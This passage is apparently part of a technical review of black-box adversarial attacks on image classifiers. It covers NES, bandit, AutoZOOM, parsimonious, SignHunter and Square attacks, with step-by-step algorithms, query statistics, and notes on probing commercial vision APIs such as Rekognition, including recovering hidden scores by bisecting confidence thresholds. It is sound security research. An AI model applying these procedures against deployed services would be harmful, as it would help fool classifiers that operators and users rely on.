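Aithal and Li nevertheless report that rounding performed poorly as a defence, and recommend adding random noise to the output instead. Rounding probably performed poorly partly because it hides little once the relevant class has a moderate probability. An attack that starts from an image of the target class avoids the region where the target's probability rounds to zero.

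### The size of a difference and its sign

A gradient estimator weights each random direction by the slope it measures there, so it uses the size of every score difference. In the earlier two-component example, the slopes along (1, 1) and (1, −1) were 1 and 3, and the weighted average recovered the gradient (2, −1). If the attacker knew only that both slopes were positive, the two directions would get equal weight and the average would be (1, 0), which gives no information about the second component.

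Over many random directions, signs alone do better than this example suggests. Suppose an attacker samples n normally distributed directions in d dimensions, with n much smaller than d. The weighted estimate has a cosine of about √(n/d) with the true gradient. If the attacker weights every direction equally and uses only the sign of its slope, the cosine is about 0.80 (√(2/π)) of that value. Without the slopes' sizes, the attacker therefore needs about 1.6 times as many directions to match the weighted estimate. Most of the information about the gradient's direction is in the signs, provided the attacker can observe them correctly.

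Random search needs only the sign of the difference in loss between the new image and the best so far. It proposes a change to the image and keeps it if the loss falls, a rule that *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* calls hill climbing. Applying any increasing function to the loss, such as doubling or cubing it, therefore leaves the search's path unchanged. The attacker still needs scores to compare the two images while the predicted label stays the same.

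Rounding also affects random search, by creating ties. The Square Attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues accepts a proposal only if it strictly lowers the loss. If the margin is 10 and the classifier rounds probabilities to three decimals, the search rejects every proposal that doesn't bring the margin down to about 7.6 in a single move. However, with ε = 0.05, a proposal can change a component by 0.1, a hundred times the sampling width NES uses to estimate gradients, so it is more likely to change a rounded score.

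### Why the choice of loss still matters

Random search ignores the size of the loss, but it still depends on how the loss ranks candidates. The probability margin and the logit margin can rank them differently, as an earlier example showed, and a third common loss, the cross-entropy, can disagree with both. Cross-entropy is −log p_y, where p_y is the true class's probability. An untargeted attack tries to increase it, which is the same as minimising log p_y. Consider three candidates for a classifier with many classes:

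| Candidate | True class | Highest other class | Probability margin | Logit margin | log p_y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.17 | **0.08** | 0.39 | −1.39 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | **0.22** | −0.69 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.80 | **−1.61** |

The best candidate under each loss is different and is shown in bold. Under the cross-entropy it is C, where the true class has the lowest probability, even though the remaining probability is spread too thinly for any other class to be close. Under the logit margin it is B, where the ratio of the two highest probabilities is closest to 1. With only two classes, the three losses always give the same ranking, because all of them fall as p_y falls.

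Some of these choices make no difference to gradient estimators. The gradient of log p_t for a target class t is the gradient of p_t divided by p_t, so the two point in the same direction. An attack that uses only the sign of each component, as the NES attack does, takes the same step with either one when the sampling width is small. The choice can matter for margins, which involve two classes. The probability margin subtracts one class's probability gradient from the other's, while the logit margin first divides each gradient by its class's probability. This gives the less likely class more weight and can change the direction of the step.

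*Random Logit Scaling* treats margin losses as representative and notes that attacks may use other losses for essentially the same purpose. An attacker who sees unrounded probabilities can compute any of these losses, so the choice between them is a design decision that requires no extra access to the classifier.

### What deployed image services return

Most commercial image services return scores, but only for some classes, and the scores don't add up to one, so these services don't exactly match any of the three experimental settings. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) considers score-based attacks practical in computer vision because services often expose their highest confidence scores.

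When Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision in 2018, the service returned up to ten labels per image, with the number varying from query to query, and published no complete list of its classes. The attack started from a photograph of a dog and produced a picture that looked like skiers, but the service's top label for it was "dog", at 91%. The nine scores shown for that picture add up to 634%, so they can't be softmax probabilities. The demonstration used one image, and its ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, or about 26 brightness levels, was twice the limit in the ImageNet experiments.

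Google Cloud's current *AnnotateImageResponse* documentation still describes a score between 0 and 1 for each label. For unsafe content, such as violence or nudity, the service returns one of five verbal levels from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Google Cloud says these levels are meant to keep results stable when it upgrades its models. They also hide small changes from an attacker, much as heavy rounding would.

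Amazon's Rekognition gives the caller more control. According to AWS's *DetectLabels* documentation, the service returns labels with a confidence of at least 55% by default, but the caller can set this threshold anywhere from 0 to 100% and receive up to 1,000 labels. An attacker could lower the threshold to look for a target class long before it becomes a leading label. In one example, "flower", "plant" and "tulip" each have a confidence of 99.0562%. Four decimals of a percentage are steps of 0.000001 on a scale from 0 to 1, small enough to show the fall from a margin of 10 to 9 in the table above. AWS also lets users of its custom classifiers set a minimum confidence and a maximum number of results, which it returns in order of confidence.

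Microsoft's *image analysis transparency note* similarly describes confidence values between 0 and 1 for everything its service extracts from an image. In an example from *Image tagging*, Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China, the tag "grass" has a confidence of 0.9960499405860901. This value shows no sign of deliberate rounding, though its 16 decimal places may not all be meaningful.

The softmax formula doesn't apply to these scores, so an attacker can't convert them into differences between logits without knowing how the service calculates them. An attack can still work, because random search can compare the scores directly and a gradient estimator can use any score that changes smoothly with the image.

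The input format may be a bigger obstacle, because Rekognition accepts only JPEG and PNG files. An ordinary 8-bit file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so most changes of 0.001 would disappear when the attacker saved the image. The attacker would therefore need to sample more widely than Ilyas and colleagues did on ImageNet.

A list of several labels also complicates the attacker's goal. *GSBA$^K$* (2025), which proposes a score-based attack on the top K predictions, points out that the whole list gives useful information about an image. An attack that changes only the top label may leave the correct one in second place, where a user can still see it. For example, Google's nine labels for the altered skiing picture still included "snow", "winter" and "ice".

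### Attacks without scores

A service that stops returning scores may still reveal them indirectly. If it still let callers set a confidence threshold, as Rekognition does, an attacker could submit the same image with different thresholds and see when a label disappeared. Each query would halve the range of possible scores, so ten queries would locate the score to within a tenth of a percentage point. A ranked list of labels also gives the attacker some feedback, because it shows whether the target class moves up or down. Ilyas and colleagues cited Google Photos as a system that shows labels without scores.

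When only the top label is visible, the attacker can still measure how far the original image is from the decision boundary in a given direction. The attacker draws a line from the original image to one that the classifier mislabels, and queries the midpoint. The label shows which half of the line to search next, and ten such queries locate a crossing of the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length. Repeating the search with a slightly different mislabelled image shows whether the boundary is closer in that direction. The attacker can therefore search for the direction with the smallest distance, but each measurement takes about ten queries, instead of the one needed when scores are visible.

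Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack takes a random walk towards the original input, which often needs many queries. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) reports that two later methods need considerably fewer queries by treating the label-only attack as an optimisation problem.

An attacker who gets no response from the classifier before submitting the final image can only use a transfer attack. For targeted attacks on ImageNet, the same researchers found that at most 0.2% of adversarial examples transferred from a single local model, and 3.4% from an ensemble.

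## Using the regularities of images to search fewer directions, 2018 to 2019

The NES attack draws random directions from the whole space of images, without favouring those in which a classifier's gradient is more likely to point. In 2018 researchers began to save queries by assuming that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients and that the gradient changes little between steps of an attack.

### Why random directions waste queries

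Scale the gradient to a length of 1, and take any d mutually perpendicular directions in a space of d dimensions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the slopes along them add up to 1. Random directions share this total equally on average, so each accounts for 1/d of it. Suppose an attacker measures the slopes along m such directions, multiplies each direction by its slope and adds up the results. The squared cosine between this estimate and the gradient is the sum of the m squared slopes, so

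expected squared cosine = m/d.

*On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) derives this result and proves that no other combination of the m directions comes closer to the gradient. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 dimensions, so for 100 directions m/d is 0.00066 and the cosine is about 0.026.

The attacker can raise the cosine by searching a smaller space. Suppose the attacker divides the image into a grid of 50 by 50 tiles and changes all the pixels in a tile by the same amount, separately for each colour. This leaves 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 numbers to choose. With 100 directions, the cosine with the part of the gradient that the grid can represent is now about 0.115. Reaching that figure in the full space would take about 2,000 directions.

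The grid loses any variation in the gradient within a tile. For four pixels in a row and tiles two pixels wide, a gradient of (2, 1, −1, −2) becomes (1.5, 1.5, −1.5, −1.5), which keeps 90% of its squared length. A gradient of (2, −1, −2, 1) becomes (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), which keeps only 10%. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) call the share of squared length kept A² in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*. With n numbers to choose, the expected squared cosine between the estimate and the whole gradient is A² · m/n, so the grid improves the estimate whenever A² exceeds n/d, which is 5% here. If the grid keeps half of the squared length, the cosine is 0.082, three times that from searching the full space.

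Cheng, Wu and Zhu note that restricting the search to a smaller space rules out convergence to the true optimum, however many queries the attacker makes. An attack can succeed without finding the optimum, but it will fail if no perturbation in the smaller space changes the label within the budget. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) reports that searching another small space, which contains only slowly varying wave patterns, consistently gave nearly optimal perturbations, but that the success rate fell once the space became too small. Such spaces remain in use. For a 224 by 224 image, *GSBA$^K$* samples from one with 9,408 dimensions.

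### How regular the gradient is

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) begin by arguing that NES can hardly be improved without assumptions about the gradient, because it nearly matches least squares, which is optimal when the gradient is completely unknown. Their numerical bound on the gap between the two methods is weak: for 100 queries on an ImageNet-sized input, it allows a difference of 1.25 on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1. The conclusion is still plausible, since a hundred random directions in such a large space are almost perpendicular to one another, and for perpendicular directions of equal length the two methods estimate the same gradient direction.

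An attacker who wants to do better therefore needs prior information, meaning knowledge about the gradient that doesn't come from the current queries. Ilyas and colleagues measured two sources of it on ImageNet:

- **Time.** They followed the path of NES attacks on 1,000 images and compared the true gradients at successive steps. The cosine between them was typically about 0.9. A substantial correlation remained even with an ℓ2 step of 4.0, which is about as long as an entire perturbation may be.
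- **Position.** They averaged the gradients of 5,000 images over square tiles and compared each result with the original. The cosine, which is the square root of A², stayed fairly high even for large tiles.

They also checked whether a few large components account for most of the gradient, since a technique called compressive sensing could then recover it from few measurements. They found no such concentration when they represented the gradient in pixels, wavelets or principal components.

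Another of their experiments shows why an attack can succeed without much of the gradient. They changed every component of each image by 0.05 in a single step, using the correct sign for a random 20% of the components and random signs for the rest. About 60% of the signs were therefore correct, and the step fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images.

### The bandit attack

Ilyas and colleagues used both kinds of prior by treating gradient estimation as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only that action's payoff. Here the action is a guess at the gradient, and the payoff is the slope of the loss along that guess. The attacker keeps a running estimate v and improves it slightly each round.

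Let L be the cross-entropy, which an untargeted attack tries to increase. In each round the attacker draws a random direction u of length about 1, queries two points near the current image x, and updates v:

v_new = v + η · [L(x + h(v + a·u)) − L(x + h(v − a·u))] / (a·h) · u.

The constants h and a determine how far the two points lie from the image and from each other, and η sets the size of the update. The attacker then moves the image along v for an ℓ2 attack, or along the sign of each component of v for an ℓ∞ attack, and brings it back within the budget if necessary.

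If the loss is nearly linear around x, v cancels out of the difference, which becomes 2ah times the slope along u. Each round therefore adds to v an estimate from a single direction, like those that NES averages. NES discards its estimate after every step, but the bandit attack keeps adding to v as the image moves. The bandit attack takes a step after every two queries, while the tuned NES attack in the same experiments used 100 queries per step in ℓ∞ and 10 in ℓ2.

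The ℓ∞ version uses a multiplicative update that keeps every component of v between −1 and 1. It first converts each component into p = (v + 1)/2. It then multiplies p by exp(ηΔ) and 1 − p by exp(−ηΔ), where Δ is the component's new estimate before scaling by η, and rescales the two so that they add up to 1. For example, a component at 0 moves to 0.46 when ηΔ is 0.5. Repeated positive estimates move the component closer to 1 but never past it.

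An old estimate can be worth many new measurements. If D is the squared cosine between the old estimate and the present gradient, Cheng, Wu and Zhu show that measuring the slope along it, together with m random directions, gives an expected squared cosine of

D + (1 − D) · m/(d − 1).

In 150,528 dimensions, an old estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.1 contributes as much as about 1,500 random directions, and using it takes one extra query. Their estimator measures whether the old direction still raises the loss. A stale estimate may mislead the bandit update above for longer, because that update doesn't make this check.

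With the position prior, v needs only one value per tile and colour, and the attacker enlarges it to the size of the image before each query. Ilyas and colleagues used tiles of 6 by 6 pixels, which reduced the 268,203 components of an Inception-v3 input to about 7,500.

### Queries and failures against NES

Ilyas and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images with at most 10,000 queries each. They tuned NES and the bandit attacks separately on Inception-v3. The last two columns cover only the images on which NES succeeded.

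| Attack | Failure rate, ℓ∞ | Failure rate, ℓ2 | Mean queries, ℓ∞ | Mean queries, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 34.4% | 1,735 | 2,938 |
| Bandits, time prior | 11.6% | 30.4% | 1,214 | 2,421 |
| Bandits, time prior and tiles | 4.6% | 15.5% | 703 | 999 |

With both priors, the attack used 2.5 times fewer queries in ℓ∞ and 2.9 times fewer in ℓ2. It failed 4.8 times less often in ℓ∞ and 2.2 times less often in ℓ2. The paper's text gives larger figures, a fivefold saving in ℓ2 queries and a sixfold drop in ℓ∞ failures, which its table doesn't support. In ℓ2, most of the saving came from the tiles. The time prior alone cut queries by 18%, and adding the tiles cut the remaining queries by 59%.

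The bandit attack's advantage over NES was less consistent on other classifiers, where it kept the settings tuned on Inception-v3. In ℓ2 attacks on VGG16, an older ImageNet network, the bandit attack failed on 17.2% of images and NES on 11.6%. On the images where NES succeeded, the mean number of queries was almost the same, at 1,219 for the bandit attack and 1,244 for NES. On ResNet-50 the ℓ2 failure rates were nearly equal. In ℓ∞ attacks, however, the bandit attack failed less often on all three classifiers.

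Andriushchenko and colleagues later ran the bandit attack with both priors on 1,000 images and obtained somewhat better results on Inception-v3, with failure rates of 3.4% in ℓ∞ and 9.8% in ℓ2. They did not rerun NES, so their experiment confirms how well the attack performs but not its advantage over NES.

### AutoZOOM's smaller space

Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, kept ZOO's aim of a small perturbation and its loss, but replaced its component-by-component estimates with random directions. AutoZOOM searches over a short list of numbers δ′ and uses a decoder D to turn it into a full-size perturbation:

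x′ = x + D(δ′).

The simpler of AutoZOOM's two decoders enlarges a small image by interpolation, as ZOO does. The other is half of an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. Tu and colleagues hoped that a decoder trained to produce natural images would also produce perturbations with faint, meaningful shapes. Training the autoencoder takes no queries, but the attacker needs suitable images. For ImageNet, Tu and colleagues used about 9,000 from the same ten classes as the attacked images and the targets.

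AutoZOOM also varies q, the number of random directions. Each estimate takes q + 1 queries, one at the current image and one along each direction. The attack uses a single direction until it first succeeds, because Tu and colleagues' bound on the estimation error barely changes with q while q is small. It then uses several directions to shrink the perturbation. Using more than four brings little further benefit.

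They count queries up to the "initial success", the first image that the classifier assigns to the target class, with no upper limit on the perturbation. The table gives their results for targeted attacks on 50 ImageNet images. They report distortion per pixel, and the lengths here are based on the assumption that this means the squared ℓ2 length divided by the number of components.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries to first success | ℓ2 length at first success |
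|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 76% | 2,226,405 | about 3.4 |
| ZOO with autoencoder | 92% | 1,588,920 | about 6.8 |
| AutoZOOM with interpolation | 100% | 14,229 | about 5.8 |
| AutoZOOM with autoencoder | 100% | 13,525 | about 6.0 |

AutoZOOM used 99.4% fewer queries than ZOO, but its perturbation at first success was longer. The reduction was about the same, 99.35%, when both attacks had to reach a set distortion, equivalent to a perturbation length of about 7.3. All four attacks search a space of the same size, 32 by 32 by 3, so a smaller space can't explain the difference between ZOO and AutoZOOM. Most of it must come from the switch to random directions and the accompanying changes. The autoencoder needed only 5% fewer queries than interpolation, and Tu and colleagues recommend interpolation as the practical choice.

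On smaller images, the choice of baseline inflates the reported savings. The number of queries depends strongly on the initial weight given to fooling the classifier, and Tu and colleagues measure every reduction against ZOO with the lowest weight, its slowest setting. On MNIST, they report a reduction of 98.6% for AutoZOOM with the highest weight. The reduction is 96.2% when ZOO uses the same weight.

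The AutoZOOM paper also tested the attack without a decoder to isolate the effect of dimension. Searching the smaller space took 35 to 40% fewer queries than searching the full space on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and at least 95% fewer on ImageNet, where the full-space attack did not succeed within 200,000 queries. Yet the NES attack had usually succeeded in the full space with far fewer queries, though it could use much larger perturbations and averaged more directions per step. The saving on ImageNet may therefore be much smaller for other attacks.

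### The attacks under one budget

Cheng and colleagues compared these methods in untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. Every method had a limit of 10,000 queries and the same ℓ2 budget, about 16.4 for Inception-v3. The comparison included a plain random-direction attack, with and without a grid of 50 by 50 tiles. Each cell gives the failure rate and the mean number of queries over successful attacks.

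| Attack | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 4.5%, 1,718 | 1.3%, 1,081 | 1.6%, 969 |
| Random directions | 2.3%, 1,309 | 0.2%, 749 | 0.4%, 673 |
| Random directions with tiles | 0.9%, 910 | 0.0%, 372 | 0.3%, 429 |
| Bandits, time prior | 7.6%, 1,560 | 6.0%, 584 | 3.8%, 1,076 |
| Bandits, time prior and tiles | 2.8%, 874 | 5.1%, 278 | 3.2%, 512 |
| AutoZOOM | 14.6%, 2,443 | 3.8%, 1,589 | 5.2%, 2,065 |

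The second and third rows differ only in the use of tiles, so comparing them gives the clearest measure of what tiles contribute. Tiles cut the mean number of queries by 30 to 50% and slightly reduced the failure rate. The saving is far smaller than the 36-fold reduction in dimension on Inception-v3 might suggest, because tiles lose part of the gradient and because, for steps of fixed length, progress depends on the cosine instead of its square.

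The evidence for the time prior is weaker. With that prior alone, the bandit attack failed more often than NES on all three classifiers, and on ResNet-50 it also used more queries. AutoZOOM did worst on Inception-v3, partly because it tries to keep the perturbation small, which is no advantage under a fixed budget. Cheng and colleagues ran these attacks as baselines for their own method, which uses directions from another model, so they had less reason to tune the baselines.

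Tiles helped more when the classifier cleaned its input first. They raised the random-direction attack's success rate from 41.5% to 70.4% against JPEG compression and from 50.3% to 83.7% against a denoising network, probably because coarse patches survive processing that removes fine noise. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) similarly finds that slowly varying perturbations transfer better to defended classifiers but no better between undefended ones. Restricting a white-box attack to such perturbations made it less effective against one undefended network.

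### When the assumptions fail

Tiling and interpolation rely on neighbouring components having similar gradients. This is reasonable for photographs, but adjacent columns in a table of bank customers, such as age and account balance, may have nothing in common. If the gradient has no such pattern, a grid keeps on average only n/d of the gradient's squared length, which exactly cancels the gain from searching a smaller space. The attacker also loses access to many perturbations. An autoencoder might learn whatever structure other data have, and the time prior needs only a smooth loss and small steps, but Tu et al. and Ilyas et al. tested their attacks only on images.

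Searching a small space is riskier for targeted attacks because fewer perturbations lead to one particular class than to any wrong class. ZOO's attack on the bagel image, for instance, failed when it could not refine its 32 by 32 perturbation. AutoZOOM succeeded on all 50 of its images, which shows that a space of this size is often enough, though its targets came from only ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues say their method is easy to adapt to targeted attacks but report no such experiments.

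Tiles also exclude fine patterns that some classifiers are weak against. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that convolutional networks, the usual type of image classifier at the time, were particularly sensitive to vertical stripes one pixel wide. Stripes that alternate between lighter and darker average to zero over a six-pixel tile. The Square Attack starts from stripes with random signs. On a version of VGG-16, this starting pattern alone fooled the classifier on at least half of the images, so the attack's median was a single query, compared with 36 for the bandit attack with tiles. The bandit attack also fixes the size and position of its tiles in advance, so it can't move a patch to where it would lower the margin most.

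## Searching by trial without estimating a gradient, 2019 to 2020

The NES attack queries the classifier with images that differ from the current one by about 0.001 per component. It uses the results to estimate the gradient, but the images are almost never adversarial examples themselves. In 2019 three groups of researchers introduced attacks that do not estimate the gradient. These attacks try full-sized perturbations and keep the changes that help, so every query is also an attempt to fool the classifier.

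### Every component at its limit

Suppose the loss is one that the attacker wants to raise, such as the cross-entropy, and that it is close to linear around the image. A perturbation δ then changes the loss by about

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d,

where g_i is the slope for component i. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker choose each δ_i freely between −ε and +ε. The sum is therefore largest when every component moves by the full ε in the direction of its slope. With slopes of 2 and −0.1, the best perturbation is (+ε, −ε). The second component adds little, but moving it uses up none of the first component's allowance.

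The best perturbation is therefore at a corner of the allowed region, so the attacker only has to choose a sign for each component. An ℓ2 budget instead limits the perturbation's total length, so the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient, and nearly all of it goes into the first component.

Moon, An and Song (2019) checked this on real classifiers in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*. On CIFAR-10, they ran projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack, until it converged, and found that most components of the perturbation had reached +ε or −ε. ImageNet gave similar results. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because PGD's equal steps and clipping push components to the limit. Components may fall short of the limit where pixel values are close to black or white, because those values may have less than ε of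 room to change.

The space of possible signs is still huge, since an Inception-v3 input has 268,203 components and so 2^268,203 sign patterns. Royer (2026), in *Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks*, classes the parsimonious attack and the Square Attack as direct search over a combinatorial domain, meaning that they compare the loss at candidate points without estimating its gradient.

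### The parsimonious attack

Moon and colleagues divide the image into square blocks and, within each colour channel, perturb all the pixels of a block with the same sign. Every block's perturbation starts at −ε. The attacker looks for the set of blocks to raise to +ε, and measures how much raising each one increases the loss.

A plain greedy search raises the block with the largest gain, measures all the remaining blocks again, and repeats. This wastes queries on blocks that are unlikely to be chosen. The parsimonious attack keeps the old gains in a sorted list and measures only the block at the top again. For example, take four blocks:

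1. One query gives the loss at the start, and four more give gains of 0.30 for A, 0.20 for B, 0.15 for C and −0.10 for D. The attacker raises A.
2. B is now at the top. Its new gain is only 0.05, which is less than C's old gain of 0.15, so B moves down the list.
3. C's new gain is 0.12, which is more than B's 0.05. The attacker raises C.
4. B's gain is now −0.02. That is still more than D's old gain, but it isn't positive, so the search stops.

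This takes eight queries, while the plain greedy search would take ten. The attack then tests whether lowering A or C again would help. Finally, it splits each block into four, gives each new block its parent's sign, and repeats the search at the finer scale.

The attacker can safely rely on old gains only if raising other blocks never increases a block's gain. A function with this property is called submodular, and Moon and colleagues show that a classifier's loss need not be. In their two-component counterexample, raising the second component gains 0.57 when the first is low and 1.43 when the first is high. In the worked example, raising A and C might have made D worth raising too, and the attacker would not have noticed until a later pass.

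If the loss is submodular and non-negative and the search runs until no single change helps, either the set it finds or the same set with all the signs reversed reaches at least a third of the best possible value. This bound weakens as the loss departs from submodularity. To save queries, the attack makes only one raising pass and one lowering pass at each scale, so it stops well before the point where no single change helps. The experiments therefore support the attack better than the theorem does.

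On ImageNet the attack starts with a perturbation of 256 by 256 pixels, divided into blocks of 32 by 32, and enlarges it to fit the classifier. There are 192 blocks over the three colours. The attack processes them in batches of 64, so it can make its first changes before measuring all 192 gains. Moon and colleagues tested it on 10,000 images with Inception-v3, a limit of ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. It succeeded on 98.5% of images with a mean of 722 queries and a median of 237, while the bandit attack succeeded on 94.9% with a mean of 1,030. The median is only slightly more than the number of coarse blocks, so about half the images needed little or no refinement.

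In targeted attacks, both the parsimonious attack and NES succeeded on nearly every image, but the parsimonious attack averaged 7,485 queries and NES 16,284. The parsimonious attack also has only one setting, the initial block size. Moon and colleagues tried 32, 64 and 128 pixels, and the results varied much less than when they changed the settings of the bandit attack.

### SignHunter

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, search for signs by flipping them in groups. Their method, SignHunter, first flips every sign, then each half in turn, then each quarter, and so on down to single components. It keeps a flip if the loss doesn't fall and reverses it otherwise.

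The table shows the search on four components with slopes of (3, −1, −2, −1), starting from all plus signs. If the loss is linear, it changes by ε times the number in the third column. The best possible value in that column is 7.

| Trial | Signs | Value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | + + + + | −1 | |
| Flip all | − − − − | 1 | keep |
| Flip the first half | + + − − | 5 | keep |
| Flip the second half | + + + + | −1 | reverse |
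| Flip the first component | − + − − | −1 | reverse |
| Flip the second component | + − − − | 7 | keep |

Whether a group's flip is kept depends on the combined effect of its components, and those with steeper slopes have more influence. A group flip can therefore leave some components with the wrong sign, as it did with the second component here, but a later flip of a smaller group can correct them.

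An attacker could find all four signs in five queries by flipping one component at a time, while SignHunter needs six. But SignHunter reaches a value of 5 after three queries, and the simpler method takes four. The difference grows with the size of the image. If all slopes have the same magnitude and the starting signs are right in exactly one half of the image, SignHunter finds every sign in three queries, however many components there are.

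A complete pass over n components takes about 2n queries, as many as ZOO would need to estimate one full gradient. If the loss is close to linear, SignHunter is by then at least as effective as the fast gradient sign method, a white-box attack that moves every component by ε along the sign of the true gradient. In practice the attack ends much sooner, because it doesn't need most of the signs. When Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly set the signs of the 30% of components with the steepest slopes correctly and the rest at random, about 70% of the altered images fooled the classifier on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

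SignHunter makes no explicit assumption about images, but its groups are consecutive entries in the stored list of components, so they usually contain neighbouring pixels. If neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, the effects of flipping them together add up, and large flips achieve more.

With ε = 0.3, SignHunter fooled an ordinary MNIST classifier on every image, using an average of 12 queries. On an ImageNet classifier trained to resist transfer attacks, with ε = 0.0625, it raised the error rate from 26.7% to 40.6% within 20 queries and to 90.8% within 1,000. Earlier transfer attacks with the same ε had raised the rate to at most 33.4%.

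SignHunter's ℓ2 results are weaker. It changes every component by the same amount, so a perturbation of ℓ2 length 3 changes each pixel of a 28 by 28 MNIST image by about 0.11. Another attack could concentrate the same length in a few pixels. On ImageNet, the bandit attack needed fewer queries than SignHunter under the ℓ2 constraint at success rates above about 35%.

### The Square Attack

The parsimonious attack and SignHunter work through the image in a fixed order. The Square Attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues chooses its changes at random. It applies random search, a method that Rastrigin introduced in 1963, to the corners of the ℓ∞ region:

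1. Start with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and each colour, add +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose the side of a square from a fixed schedule, and place the square at a random position.
3. For each colour, pick +ε or −ε at random and set the perturbation to that value throughout the square. Clip the image to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Query the classifier. Keep the new image if its margin is strictly lower than the best so far, and discard it otherwise.
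5. Stop if the margin is below zero or the query budget has run out. Otherwise return to step 2.

For example, the stripes in one row of one colour might be + − − +. Setting the two middle pixels to + changes each by 2ε and gives + + + +. If this raises the margin, the attacker discards the change and has wasted one query. A later square can overwrite an accepted one, so mistakes can be corrected.

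The schedule sets each square's area as a fraction p of the image's area, starting at 5%, which gives a side of 50 pixels in a 224-by-224 image. With a budget of 10,000 queries, p halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 rounds. The side shrinks to 35, 25 and 18 pixels in the first 200 rounds and reaches 3 after 8,000. Large squares can lower the margin quickly at first, but later most large changes would undo earlier gains, so small ones are more likely to help.

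The ℓ2 version must divide a fixed perturbation length among all the pixels. It starts from a grid of 5 by 5 patches, each with one strongly raised and one strongly lowered centre. In each round it picks two random windows, removes the perturbation from one and adds the freed length to the other. Squared lengths add up, so if the perturbations in the two windows have lengths 3 and 4, the remaining one can have length 5. The attack mixes a new two-centred pattern into the remaining window and rescales the result to keep the whole perturbation at length ε before clipping. It also reuses any length that earlier clipping removed.

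Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the margin loss worked poorly for targeted attacks on ImageNet, probably because the highest-scoring class other than the target keeps changing among the 1,000 classes and successive changes to the image cancel out. They instead minimised the cross-entropy for the target class, which depends on the scores of all classes.

### Why squares

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters over the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under each filter. A perturbation can have its greatest effect on one of these sums only if it changes every pixel under the filter. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore asked which shape with a given number of pixels contains the most filter positions.

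A filter of 3 by 3 pixels fits into a rectangle of a by b pixels in (a − 2)(b − 2) positions. With 36 pixels to change, the counts are:

| Shape | Positions |
|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 16 |
| 4 by 9 | 14 |
| 3 by 12 | 10 |
| 2 by 18 | 0 |

They prove that a square, or the nearest thing to one, is always best.

This argument concerns only the largest possible effect on the first layer. To reach that maximum, the signs of the changes would have to match those of the filter's weights, but the attack gives a whole square one sign per colour. An edge-detecting filter's weights may add up to zero, in which case it would respond only at the square's border.

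A second argument supports using a single sign. If the gradient is constant across a square of side h, all h² changes add up when they have the same sign. With independent random signs, most of them cancel and the net effect is of order h. The first squares on ImageNet have a side of 50, so a single sign gives a net effect of 2,500 units, helpful or harmful, compared with about 40 for random signs.

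The first argument applies less well to networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters cover non-adjacent pixels. The Square Attack still fooled three such networks on every image, with averages of 48 to 86 queries.

### What the convergence proof covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that a form of random search converges. After T rounds, the smallest expected gradient length over those rounds is at most of order 1/√T. The proof assumes that the random changes average to zero and overlap to some extent with every possible gradient direction.

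The attack itself fails the second condition. Suppose the slopes form a checkerboard of +1 and −1. Any square of 2 by 2 pixels contains two of each, so adding a constant to all four pixels does not change a linear loss and gives no information about the gradient. (The paper's formula for this pattern contains a misprint, but the argument holds for a checkerboard.) The proof does cover a variant that draws a separate sign for each pixel in the square, but that variant is slower in practice.

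The theorem also differs from the experiments in other ways. It applies only to smooth functions, which excludes networks built from the common ReLU units, and it puts no limit on the perturbation. It requires smaller steps for longer runs, whereas the attack's squares shrink in area but still change components by 2ε. The search could also converge to a point where the gradient is almost zero but the classifier is still correct.

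### Which parts save the queries

Andriushchenko and colleagues removed the attack's components one at a time on ResNet-50, using 1,000 images, ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Every version succeeded on all the images, so their average query counts are directly comparable.

| Pixels changed together | Signs | Start | Mean queries | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | One per pixel and colour | Random | 393 | 132 |
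| Scattered | One per pixel and colour | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per pixel and colour | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Stripes | **73** | **11** |

Changing from scattered pixels to squares matters most, cutting the mean from 339 queries to 73 when each colour has a single sign. Using one sign per colour saves only 15% with scattered pixels but more than half with squares, as one would expect if neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. The stripes mainly help with easy images, since they more than halve the median but reduce the mean by only a fifth. Ten runs of the full attack with different random numbers gave means that varied by about 2 queries, so even the smaller differences in the table are unlikely to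 be chance. However, all the results in the table come from one network.

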